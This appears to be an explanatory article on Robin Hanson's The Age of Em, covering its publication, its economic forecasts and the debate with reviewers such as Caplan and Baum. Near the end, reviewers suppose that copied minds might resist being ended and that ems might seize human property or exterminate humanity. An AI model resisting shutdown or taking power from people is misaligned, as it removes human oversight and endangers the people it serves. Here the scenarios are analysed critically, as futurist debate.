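# Robin Hanson's The Age of Em (Oxford University Press, 2016)

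## What is The Age of Em, and how did Oxford University Press come to publish it?

*The Age of Em: Work, Love, and Life when Robots Rule the Earth* is a book by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Oxford University Press published the hardback on 1 June 2016 and a revised paperback in 2018. The book describes a future society in which most workers are software copies of human brains. Hanson calls these copies "ems", short for emulations, and works out over about four hundred pages what they would earn, how they would live and govern themselves, and whom they would love. On the book's website, Hanson (2016) expects ems to become cheap "within perhaps a century" and then to displace humans in most jobs.

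The book is nonfiction, though its premise comes from science fiction. Hanson takes the technology as given and uses ordinary physics, economics and sociology to work out what would follow. He notes in the *Introduction* that ems had been a staple of fiction for decades, and that futurists such as Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom had discussed them too. Most of these writers, he thinks, asked whether an em would be conscious, whether it would still be the same person, or when the technology could be built. The few who asked about society mostly described utopias or dystopias. Hanson wanted to describe em society as an economic historian might describe a past century, including the dull parts.

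### What an em is

An em is a working whole brain emulation, a software mind that thinks and behaves like the person whose brain was scanned. Hanson defines it as the result of scanning a particular brain to record the features and connections of its cells, then building a computer model that processes signals according to those features and connections. A good enough em has "close to the same overall input ...".

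That takes a scan of one person's brain, a set of cell models and a computer that is large and fast enough. The scan shows where each cell lies, what type it is and which other cells it connects to. The models describe how each type of cell turns the signals it receives into the signals it sends. With both loaded on the computer, and with eyes, ears, hands and a mouth attached (real or simulated), one should be able to talk to the result and give it a job.

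Hanson explained the idea most plainly in an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, where he compared it to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer could work out how the old program works and write a new one that does the same things. Or the programmer could write an emulator, a layer that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged without understanding it. Making an em means taking the second approach with a brain. Engineers would need to understand brain cells as computing devices, but not how billions of them together produce a sense of humour or legal skill.

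Much of the book depends on that ignorance. Nobody in Hanson's scenario understands the ported mind, so it can't be usefully redesigned. Its owner can switch it on and off, copy it, erase it, run it faster or slower, and make a few tweaks. Ems therefore stay recognisably human, which is why an economist can say anything about them. Hanson told Fitch that an em scanned today and started tomorrow would at first need convincing that it was the em, because it would remember being the human the day before. From then on the two would have different experiences and slowly become less alike.

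The definition is deliberately about behaviour. A model could satisfy it without anyone having settled whether the model feels anything, a question Hanson leaves to others. He also assumes that emulation is possible and does not try to establish this from scratch. In *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?*, a profile for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Wescott (2016) noted that Hanson relied for the technical case on *Whole Brain Emulation: A Technical Roadmap*, a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

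### Hanson before the book

Hanson came to economics late, after training in physics and the philosophy of science. His curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists work on machine learning at Lockheed's Artificial Intelligence Center from 1984 to 1989 and on Bayesian statistics at NASA's Ames Research Center from 1989 to 1993. The book's jacket describes these jobs as nine years of artificial intelligence research. He then took a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology and joined George Mason in 1999.

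By 2016 Hanson had been writing about emulations for more than twenty years. He published "If Uploads Come First" in the futurist magazine *Extropy* in 1994, using "upload," the older word for an em. He followed it with a paper on economic growth under machine intelligence in 1998 and a chapter titled "Economics of Brain Emulations" in 2008. None of this was mainstream economics. By April 2022 the 1994 article had 78 citations and the 2008 chapter had 13, while his best-known papers on other subjects had several hundred.

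Hanson did have one institutional affiliation related to the topic. He was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, according to the biography on his university page. The institute studied large risks and humanity's long-run prospects. Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, directed it from its founding in 2005 until its closure, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. The two men disagree about how advanced AI is likely to arrive, but Bostrom told Wescott that Hanson was "perhaps the most original thinker out there in the social sciences today".

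### From pre-book to hardback

*The Age of Em* began as an experiment in how to write a book. Hanson had found it hard to work out what he thought about a complicated subject while also trying to entertain a general reader, so he proposed to do one and then the other. He would first write a blunt, technical "pre-book" and circulate it privately to people able to attack it, then write a readable version once they had. In *Wanted: Know-It-Some Critics*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he announced that he had 62,000 words of pre-book on "em econ" and was looking for critics beyond his own acquaintances, who had already made him change a good deal.

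Hanson would not post the draft openly because he might want to sell it later, so he required critics to "know something about something". They had to know far more than a typical high school graduate about brains, computers, business or some other part of the social world, but they did not need a doctorate.

Eighteen months later, in *Oxford To Publish The Age Of Em*, Hanson thanked 137 readers for their comments and announced that the press would publish a longer and broader version of the draft in spring 2016. It now ran to 212,000 words, nearly three and a half times its former length. (Wescott says the draft went to 500 intellectuals, academics and futurists before publication, so perhaps a quarter or more of them wrote back.) The pre-book had 21 short chapters, with economics near the middle. The Oxford manuscript had six parts, one of which expanded the three chapters on physics, existence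 and "farewells" to cover the physical side of em life, with new material on cooling and buildings. The book never quite became the readable second version that the plan called for. In the preface to the hardback, which Fitch quotes, Hanson concedes that it "reads more like an encyclopedia than a narrative".

Oxford University Press took *The Age of Em* partly because it had already published books on related subjects. It published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, in 2008, and *Human Enhancement*, which he edited with Julian Savulescu, in 2009. Bostrom's own *Superintelligence*, on machines that greatly exceed human intellect, followed in 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Hanson had already contributed a chapter on social collapse and extinction to the first collection and one on "truth orientation" to the second.

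A reader commenting on the announcement asked whether Bostrom had played a role in the choice of publisher. Hanson replied that "Oxford's previously publishing related books definitely helped sell them", where "them" must mean the people at the press. The reply must be his, because its writer says he could publish "exactly what I have now" but will keep fiddling until the publisher is ready. He was giving his impression of what persuaded his editors, and he didn't name the books. Bostrom had written or edited all three of the obvious candidates. Nothing in the reply suggests that he recommended Hanson to Oxford, but Bostrom's books had already shown the press that the subject could sell.

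Hanson told Wescott that the press paid him an advance of only $1,000. He did much of the selling himself, giving more than 75 talks, and had a thousand index-card-sized advertisements to hand out. He sold one copy at one of the talks, at the Cato Institute in Washington.

The printed book kept the subtitle and the six parts that Hanson had announced as tentative: Basics, Physics, Economics, Organization, Sociology and Implications. They run from the sciences with the firmest theory to those that depend more on data, and the last part covers the transition, variations on the scenario and policy. By publication the book had thirty chapters. Open Library lists the first edition at 426 pages, 32 of them references. The word "robots" in the subtitle is a little misleading, because most of Hanson's ems have no robot bodies and do office work in virtual reality.

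The jacket of Hanson's *The Age of Em* carries endorsements from the physicist Sean Carroll, the business scholar Andrew McAfee, the investor Marc Andreessen, the novelist David Brin, Google's chief economist Hal Varian and the columnist Matt Ridley. Brin was a natural choice because Hanson cites his fiction among the earlier treatments of ems. Andreessen is the most guarded, praising a vision that "may or may not come true". All six admire the book's imagination or rigour, but none was a neuroscientist and none vouches for the premise that brains can be emulated within a century.

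### The 2018 paperback

Hanson has said that he picked the topic because it would draw him in and so make him finish. *Age of Em Paperback* reprints the new preface, in which he says he delivered the "final" text on the due date but remained obsessed with the topic. He kept collecting notes for additions and used them when a paperback became possible. The hardback had done better than he felt he had a right to expect, and he wondered whether it would be the best book he would ever write. If so, he reasoned, he might as well make it as good as he could.

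The revised edition has 18% more words and 42% more citations. Hanson had ideas for making his "dense semi-encyclopedia" easier to enjoy, but he used most of the new space for his original purpose of showing how many reasonable conclusions one can draw about a single future scenario. He called the result "only a bit easier to read". The American edition came out on 5 June 2018. Hanson wrote that day that the British edition had appeared a month earlier, but the British bookseller BookCurl lists it under 5 April.

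In the blog post that reprinted the preface, Hanson lists five new sections:

- *Anthropomorphize* concerns the habit of reading human traits into machines, a charge to which any book about software with bosses and lovers is open.
- *Motivation* shares its title with a section of the chapter on method, where the subject is why the future deserves study at all.
- *Slavery* takes up the ownership of ems, which the hardback had treated briefly under the heading of rights.
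- *Foom* is about a local intelligence explosion, in which one AI project improves itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world.
- *After Ems* looks beyond the em era, which Hanson expects to last only a year or two by the calendar.

According to the book's website, there are four new sections. That count probably excludes *Motivation*, because the site's table of contents already includes a section of that name but none of the other four.

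*The Age of Em* has sold respectably for an academic book with so odd a premise. According to Hanson's CV, it has sold over 11,000 copies and had 151 scholarly citations by April 2022. *The Elephant in the Brain*, his book with Kevin Simler on hidden motives, which Oxford published in January 2018, sold over 21,000 copies. *The Age of Em* still has some readers. Hanson gave a talk on it at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico in 2026, and in June of that year Pathways to Progress, in *Join Robin Hanson Book Q&A*, invited members of its monthly reading group to discuss the book and then question Hanson.

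In the preface, Hanson also answers a complaint he had evidently heard many times, that he never says outright whether he loves or hates the world he describes. He says a verdict would give critics an excuse to dismiss the analysis, because they could claim he had bent it to support his own values. He also didn't think his silence would cause anyone to neglect the moral questions, since every audience at the more than 100 talks he had given on the book had raised them.

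This is a sensible policy for a forecaster, but Hanson does not keep to it strictly. In the last part of the book, he judges the em world by the standards people usually apply to distant futures, such as how warm and moral the inhabitants are, and by the utilitarian standard of how many of them find their lives worth living. He says it "does well" on all of them. The book's official description similarly ends with the sentence "To most ems, it seems good to be an em."

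## What does the book forecast, and by what reasoning?

Hanson assumes that brain emulation is cheap, then applies standard results from one field after another and combines them into a single baseline scenario. When the science doesn't settle a number, he picks either the most likely value or one simple enough to work with. He told Fitch that this simplifying was like looking for the keys under the lamppost, which he thinks theorists usually do.

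Hanson describes the em economy after it has settled down, because an equilibrium is easier to analyse than a transition. He forecasts what will probably happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, rather than what he might hope for or want to warn against. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason who disliked much of the book, granted on Econlib that nobody could accuse him of wishful thinking.

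### The assumptions that carry the weight

Anyone with blank hardware can copy an em, and the copy starts with the same memories and skills. An em's owner can also change its speed. A brain does many things in parallel, so adding processors makes the emulation run faster. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed.

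Engineers can tweak an em's mind, much as drugs alter a mood, but they can't redesign it, so ems go on thinking like people.

Hanson assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. Governments could prevent this scenario by restricting copying ems, but he thinks that would take strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance. He also assumes that ems arrive well before any other kind of human-level AI.

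Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes Hanson's odds for his forecasts in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. Hanson expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the situations that arise if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall. Taken literally, these figures suggest that Hanson gave the assumptions about a one-in-three chance of holding.

### Why wages fall

A company that needs a thousand programmers today has to find a thousand people. In the em economy, it can find one excellent programmer and make a thousand copies. If programmers earn ten times what it costs to run them, competing companies will profit by making more, and they will keep copying until an additional programmer's earnings barely cover the cost of the hardware.

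Caplan quotes Hanson's conclusion that wages should fall "to near the full cost of the computer hardware needed to run em brains". Hanson calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The argument failed for industrial societies because people had fewer children than they could afford, but it applies to ems because making another adult worker takes only a spare computer.

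Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 humans have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks are available. The forecast depends on enough ems being willing to be copied and not banding together to keep wages up. If only one or two people had been scanned, whoever controlled the copies could hold out for higher wages.

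*The Age of Em* forecasts that talent will no longer earn a premium, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Lawyers will cost little more than janitors, and firms will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. Slavery will remain possible but will earn slave owners little, because free ems will already work for wages barely above subsistence.

Humans can't compete with ems. Hanson explained why in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), an interview with Paula Klein, an editor at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, that was published soon after the book. Ordinary machines are very different from people, so each can be better at some jobs. But ems are so similar to people that if they are cheaper at one job, they are probably cheaper at nearly all of them.

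The book forecasts that copies of very few people will do most of the work. It attributes this work to the 1,000 most productive clans, though in interviews Hanson has usually said "a few hundred". A clan is all the copies that descend from one scanned human. The first people scanned will be at the peak of their careers, and the scan will probably destroy the brain. Later, employers will want younger minds that can adapt to the em world. Hanson told Fitch that parents would then be asked for permission to destructively scan their most promising children.

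### How fast the economy grows

Cheap labour also removes what Hanson considers the main limit on growth. As he explained in *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), an industrial economy can build machines quickly but can't raise skilled workers at the same pace, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before. In a textbook model where machines account for a third of output, doubling the machines alone raises output by about 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Ems make it possible to double both, because the factories that build machines can also build the computers that ems run on.

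Hanson argues that the em economy's growth depends mainly on how quickly factories can produce more factories, computers and power plants. The high speed of em minds matters little, and he lists the idea that it drives growth among his "growth myths". An em that thinks a thousand times faster costs a thousand times as much to run, so it does roughly the work of a thousand slower ems at the same total cost.

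Hanson estimates this in two ways. One is to look at how fast manufacturing equipment can reproduce its own mass. In a passage Caplan quotes in a second Econlib post, Hanson notes that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took no longer, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. He also estimates that machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity and value to those they contain. A printer can't make the chips that ems run on, so these figures show what is possible for some equipment but not yet for a whole economy.

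The other estimate comes from history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a curve to two million years of estimated world output. He found long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. The change to farming was sharp, but the change to industry has been far more gradual and, in his model, was still under way when he wrote. He also compared these periods with the earlier growth of animal brains.

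| Period | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred model | Speed-up over the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

If the next jump is the same size as one of these three, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. But this estimate starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, the rate that industry approaches in the model, and the world economy has never grown that fast. Hanson usually says that it doubles every 15 years, so in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he estimates that growth sped up only about 60-fold from farming to industry. Another 60-fold jump would cut the doubling time from 15 years to three months. A different model in the 1998 paper, which fits the data almost as well, allows a doubling time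 anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

By this method, the book estimates a doubling time of one week to one month, though Hanson concedes that it is "only a weak clue". He uses one month for the rest of the book. At that rate the economy doubles twelve times in a year, growing to about 4,096 times its initial size. The same growth would take 180 years at today's rate.

Annual growth depends heavily on the estimated doubling time. An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, while one that doubles every week grows by a factor of more than four quadrillion. Reviewers disputed whether any of these rates was credible.

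### Why the typical em is a kilo-em

Hanson uses the monthly doubling to work out how fast ems run. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, lives through about 83 subjective years in a month. In an interview with the podcaster Jim Rutt, Hanson rounded this to a century and matched it to the length of an em's useful career, after which its mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger workers. The book allows careers of up to a few centuries. A kilo-em can therefore learn a trade, practise it and retire before the economy has changed much, while slower ems' jobs change in mid-career.

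Hanson's economic forecasts depend on one another. If the economy doubled every three months, the same reasoning would make the typical em about 330 times as fast as a human, and the calculations that use its speed would change too. This complicates one of his defences of the book. He told Fitch that he almost never combines several details to reach a conclusion, so readers can reject many of them and keep the rest. That is true of his remarks on swearing or group singing.

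### A day's work, a retirement and a conversation

Spurs, copies that an em makes for a short task and then ends or retires, do most of the work in the em economy. For example, an em who has slept well and is just back from holiday starts the working day by making a thousand copies of herself, each as fresh as she is, and gives each an hour-long task. If they are kilo-ems, they finish 3.6 seconds later by an ordinary clock. The original can then go back on holiday, with a thousand hours of work done, about six months of a full-time job.

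Hanson bases the hour on fatigue research, which found that mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute during work and recovers by about 1% a minute during rest. People therefore need a break every hour or two, and an employer can avoid paying for the break by ending the spur when it gets tired. Hanson thinks spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, since nobody has to pay for their sleep or leisure, but the original learns nothing from their work.

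Hanson expects spurs to accept ending because ems will regard it as a part of their lives that they have chosen not to remember. Ems who feel differently can decline to make spurs, but they will get less work and leave fewer copies, so the economy will gradually fill with ems who don't mind.

Alexander gives an example of how an em could retire. If running an em at human speed costs $100 a year and the em has saved $10, it can slow to a thousandth of human speed. It then costs only 10 cents a year to run, which its savings earn at 1% interest. The em can continue indefinitely, experiencing one subjective week about every 19 years.

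The arithmetic is correct, but a 1% interest rate is far too low for this economy. If savings grew as fast as output, $10 would earn about $10 in the first month, and the em could afford to run at about human speed, still a thousandth of a former kilo-em's working speed. Running slower is also risky because, Hanson warns, a slow retiree lives only as long as em civilisation stays stable. At a thousandth of human speed, two calendar years pass in under 18 subjective hours.

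Speed also limits how far apart ems can be and still converse comfortably. Two people can do so if the delay is no longer than a human reaction time, about a tenth of a second. Light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back. A kilo-em experiences that delay as a thousand times longer, or a tenth of a second, so kilo-ems need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other. A kilo-em in New York would wait at least 26 subjective seconds for an answer from one in Los Angeles.

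### Cities, clans and government

Hanson expects most ems to live in a handful of enormous cities, each in effect its own nation. In Angle Journal, he reports that doubling a city's population raises productivity by about 10% per person but raises the cost of traffic congestion by 34% per person. Ems avoid most of the congestion because they meet in virtual reality and rarely need to move their hardware, so it does little to limit the size of their cities.

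Hanson also gives a looser historical argument for large cities. Foragers lived in bands of a few dozen, farmers in villages of about a thousand, and industrial people in cities of about a million. Each number is roughly the square of the one before, and continuing the pattern would give em cities of about a trillion. The pattern rests on three rough numbers, and the argument about congestion is a much better reason to expect large cities.

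The cities would be ugly from outside. Cooling pipes would take up about half their volume, perhaps carrying ice slurry in and nearly boiling water out. The few kilo-ems who need physical bodies would be a millimetre or two tall, because a fast mind can only control a small body well. Everyone else would work in virtual offices and spend their leisure time in very beautiful virtual places. Hanson expects them to have little leisure, because they would work perhaps 12 subjective hours a day.

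Clans take over much of what families, banks and insurers do now. Members trust one another more than identical twins do, so a clan can borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate wages for all of them. It can also use the records of millions of near-identical lives to advise a member on a job or a marriage. Ems work in teams drawn from several clans. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, employers copy the whole team if it does well.

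Copying makes ordinary democracy difficult. If each em had one vote, a clan could win an election by making more copies of itself, so Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. He also thinks strong central rulers become more practical, because a ruler can run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with its own spurs (short-lived copies).

A ruler can prove its good faith without revealing secrets. The ruler and a doubtful citizen each put a spur, a short-lived copy of themselves, into a sealed computer that Hanson calls a safe. The ruler's spur shows the secret evidence to the citizen's spur. The safe then releases a single bit, yes or no, and both spurs end. The citizen learns only whether its copy found the evidence convincing.

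Hanson would like to see some of his forecasts about government come true. He reasons that fierce competition rewards efficient institutions, so he expects em cities to use decision markets, in which speculators bet on what would happen under each of several policies and the prices guide the choice. But as Alexander points out, Hanson has spent decades trying to persuade people to adopt prediction markets, which makes this forecast less informative than the one about wages.

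### Love, children and belief

Ems don't need sex to reproduce, and some may suppress the desire for it so that they can work harder. But Hanson expects most to still want romance and long-term partners, because these desires are deeply rooted in the human minds that were scanned. Everyone is very good-looking in virtual reality. If employers want more men than women, or the reverse, couples can adjust by running at different speeds. Some ems let anyone have a copy of them as a lover, and a real relationship has to be better than that alternative.

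Em children are rare because an employer can train one em and then copy the adult. Millions of workers may come from, and remember, the same childhood, which makes em children a little like celebrities. Most ems at any time are 50 or older in subjective years, near the age when their productivity peaks.

Hanson also expects a return to religion, hierarchy and respect for hard work. He thinks farming societies needed strong social pressure to make former foragers behave like farmers, and that people have drifted back towards foragers' values as they became rich enough to ignore that pressure. Ems would be poor, so he expects the pressure to work again. He told Fitch that this view of why values changed was "certainly questionable".

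### What happens to ordinary humans

Humans lose their wages but keep their property. Hanson compares them to retirees living on investments, because they owned everything the em economy grew from. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but their total wealth rises very quickly. If a person's savings grew as fast as output, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year.

Hanson says that humans will be rich "collectively", which is little comfort to someone with no savings. He advises people to hold assets other than their ability to work, or to buy insurance against losing it. He told Klein that the change could take as little as five years once it began, which would leave little time to start saving.

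Ems could decide to take the humans' property. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that they won't, because they would depend on the same courts and financial markets as humans and would have social ties to them. Ems would also expect to retire, and a precedent for robbing slow, unproductive property owners would threaten them too. Reviewers doubted that ems would hold back for these reasons.

Humans would live mostly away from the em cities, as foragers and subsistence farmers now live at the edges of industrial society. The ems would feel grateful to humans but would not respect them much.

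Hanson infers from the length of earlier eras that the em era will last only a year or two of calendar time. His 1998 paper counts about nine doublings of output in the foraging era and between seven and eight in the farming era. At one doubling a month, two years of the em era would allow 24. To a typical em, those two years would feel like two thousand. Hanson told Klein that he does not know what comes next, but that humans and retired ems will care greatly about it.

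## What did reviewers object to, and how did Hanson reply?

The reviews ranged from admiration to horror. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times wrote that the book "succeeds on its own terms", as Hanson quotes in *FT Reviews Age of Em*. Steven Poole of the Guardian called it "fanatically serious" and its future "quite horrific for everyone involved", as Hanson reports in *Guardian on Age of Em*. Reason's reviewer found it fascinating. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the technical roadmap that Hanson relied on, predicted in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that it was "bound to be a classic", partly because most readers would disagree with large parts of it. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the sociologist Steve Fuller later reviewed it in academic journals, Baum in Futures and Fuller in the Journal of Posthuman Studies.

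Bryan Caplan argued with Hanson about the book for longer than any other reviewer. He posted ten criticisms in June 2016, and the two were still trading posts in late July. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson thanked him for saying what others wouldn't. Hanson said that people who found the book too weird mostly kept quiet, while those who expected superintelligent machines found it not weird enough and wrote reviews. He thought six of the ten criticisms were mainly about language. The two he took most seriously concerned growth and the treatment of ems.

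### Bottlenecks and monthly doubling

Caplan thought that hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent output from doubling every month. He wrote on Econlib that zoning alone might prevent it, and that even the friendliest governments have many other rules. Natural resources and good locations would run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Doubling that rate would cut the doubling time for output from 15 years to about seven and a half, which is still 90 times as long as Hanson's estimate of a month.

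Hanson replied that one could have used the same argument to rule out farming and industry. He said that obstacles delay the start of a new era, and that his book is about what happens once people have overcome them. The first city or nation to overcome them might quickly dominate the world, so cities and nations would have good reason to try. He suspected that in 1850 Caplan would have thought manned flight very unlikely.

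In his rejoinder, Caplan pointed out that people were already flying in 1850. He also argued that for output to double monthly, the economy would have to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He could believe in a 1% chance of ems within a century, but he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling if ems did arrive.

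Hanson's best evidence is historical. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he wrote that growth rates have twice jumped more than fifty-fold, each time in less than one doubling time of the old economy. This is a good answer to the claim that growth can't jump. But a fifty-fold jump from today's rate would give a doubling time of 3.6 months. A one-month doubling time would take a 180-fold jump, which is larger than Hanson's usual estimate for the change from farming to industry.

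Sandberg thought the basic economic argument fairly robust, whatever one thinks of the sociology, because labour that can be copied like capital should make the economy grow radically. Fuller worried about energy. Hanson answered that an em would use much less energy than a human brain running at the same speed, and that he doubted energy would limit growth in an era lasting only a year or two. But an economy that doubled every month for two years would become about 17 million times larger. If energy use otherwise grew in step with output, cutting the energy each em uses by a factor of a thousand would offset only ten months of growth.

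Hanson and Caplan both expected ems to speed up growth, but they never agreed on how much. Caplan predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would side with him. He may have been right, but their agreement would be weak evidence about which bottlenecks would still limit growth.

### Docile ems

Employers in Hanson's scenario copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics content to serve. If they did, most of the book's detail about em life would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

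Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't motivate ems with pain. Hanson had written that employers today almost never use it, which suggests it doesn't work well in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that employers don't use it because their workers would quit. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, feared execution if they failed, and quickly built a bomb.

Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He thought the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody supposes that torture would make them more productive. He had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and found nothing to suggest that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. Caplan objected that this research covers people who are free to leave.

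In his better argument, Caplan said that slave owners often used rewards because they couldn't tell how much a slave was capable of. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile would have to kill nine slaves in ten. Em owners, Caplan wrote, could find out what an em was capable of by making a few dozen copies, threatening their lives and seeing what they achieved, then hold all the other copies to that standard.

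In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson cited research on organisations that finds performance hard to measure. But the managers in that research couldn't copy a worker and test the copy. Caplan's method would work well for tasks with a clear output, such as writing a program to a specification, but less well for judgement or original ideas, where the owner doesn't know what to ask for.

Hanson also read up on the economics of slavery. In *The Future of Slavery*, he distinguished slaves whose owners controlled nearly everything they did, such as galley rowers and cotton pickers, from those who kept some discretion and part of their earnings. The second arrangement was more common in complex jobs, where motivation matters more. Since most em jobs would be complex, he expected owners to gain little from full control and to do about as well by putting workers in debt. An em who fell on hard times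 could also run more slowly instead of becoming a slave.

The economic historian Bradley Hansen, who said he had no idea what an em was, found several mistakes in this survey. According to Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*:

- Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South. The true share ran from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina.
- Hanson wrote that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. In interviews with former slaves, as many as 10% said their father was white when the interviewer was African American, and the real figure is unknown.
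- Hanson counted indentured servitude as temporary slavery. Hansen knew of no historian who treats the two as equivalent.
- Hanson suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why owners didn't turn slaves into debtors. Historians have described well-developed credit markets that financed the purchase of slaves.

The first correction matters most because Hanson used the low figure to argue that slaves are usually a minority even where slavery is common. In parts of the South, they were the majority. His point about complex jobs doesn't depend on any of these numbers, but the errors make his quick survey a poor basis for confidence about ems.

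Caplan expected "a large majority" of ems to be slaves in effect, with little human personality, because people feel little sympathy for machines and the law would follow their feelings. He denied saying that all ems would be slaves. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan predicted that humans would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals and more like characters in a video game. Hanson pointed out that the first scans would be destructive, so the first people scanned would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or murder victims.

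In his last reply, Hanson argued that docility would be worth selecting for above all else only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. In that case slaves would be a bad investment, and owners who prevented rebellions by choosing extremely docile ems would lose the workers' creativity and initiative. Caplan thought there was no puzzle, since docile slaves save their owners the cost of frightening them. Their underlying disagreement was about whether someone can be extremely docile and also as productive as the best professionals. Neither had evidence about a workforce chosen from the whole of humanity.

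Other reviewers doubted that ems would be docile enough. Reason's reviewer thought that copies and spurs might resist being ended, since each would be a fully aware mind. Poole said that if someone offered to upload him and destroy his body, he would take it as a threat of murder, and the first ems would have minds like his. Hanson answered that among billions of people, a few willing ones are enough to fill the em world. This is a good reply to Poole, but it also supports Caplan's argument, because employers who can search billions of people for those willing to be scanned and ended can also search for obedient ones.

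### The five-page test

Caplan had estimated that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if owners copied robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson thought docility mattered much less than that and challenged him to check five pages at random. Caplan limited the selection to the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and a random number generator gave him pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan commented on them passage by passage and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

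In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 23 passages that Caplan had addressed. He set aside one where Caplan disputed a word, one that Caplan couldn't judge, and two that he thought Caplan had misread. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Half of these disagreements rested on the premise that ems are robot-like, and Hanson said that without it Caplan would have found him only 31% wrong.

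Caplan didn't explain how he got 80%, but his only comment on three of the seven passages that Hanson counted as agreements was "Very vague, but ok." Giving no credit for those three produces almost exactly 80%. Hanson's lower figure assumes that Caplan would have agreed with all six passages that Caplan rejected as too human. Leaving those six out gives a figure in between.

| Way of counting | Passages wrong | Share |
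|---|---|---|
| Hanson's count | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| No credit for the three vague passages | 15 of 19 | 79% |
| The six "robot-like" disagreements counted as correct | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| The six left out | 6 of 13 | 46% |

Reviewers who accepted one of Hanson's claims sometimes agreed only in part. Caplan accepted that an em economy would grow "much faster", but he took this to mean a few extra percentage points a year.

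Hanson had asked for a comparison with the academic consensus, but Caplan gave his own opinions without citations. The test therefore measures how far one sceptical economist believed the book rather than how accurate it is. It does show that Hanson's details are less independent than he told Fitch, because a reader who rejects one premise about motivation has to reject about a third of the passages tested.

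### Would humans keep their property?

Hanson had offered "a reasonable hope" that ems would leave humans and their property alone. Caplan replied that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing everything humans own, the chance that at least one of a hundred generations would do so is about 39% (1 − 0.995^100). He thought a hundred generations could pass in a single human year.

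A hundred generations a year is too many for Hanson's typical em, the kilo-em. It lives a thousand subjective years in a calendar year, so each generation would last only ten. With 25-year generations, there would be 40 a year, and the risk would be 18% in the first year and 33% over two. If a generation lasts as long as a kilo-em's career, about a century, the risk is about 5% a year. The 0.5% risk per generation is also only an illustration. But Caplan is still right on his main point, that an arrangement that seems very safe to each generation of ems can be quite dangerous to humans.

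Hanson said that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. He said that a reasonable hope was not a promise, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era. Caplan asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

The question came up again on 17 October 2016, when Caplan and Hanson debated whether robots would eventually dominate the world (Soho Forum, 2016). Afterwards Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%, though he wasn't sure what he had actually said. Even as an upper limit, 30% is a much higher risk than readers would expect from a comparison of humans with comfortable retirees.

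Caplan meant his calculation to show where Hanson's own premises led. He didn't expect that outcome. He thought docile ems would never rebel and humans would own everything, like shareholders who don't work in the factory.

Baum (2017) argued in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* that if ems were much smarter than humans and eager for profit, they could trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. Humans would then probably die out or barely survive. Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em* that less intelligent people have usually kept their wealth, and that retirees today control a great deal of wealth although they are physically, mentally and socially weaker than workers.

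The example of retirees shows that property can survive differences in ability, but those differences are small compared with the gap between a human and a mind that runs a thousand times faster. Retirees also vote in the same elections as workers and are often their parents.

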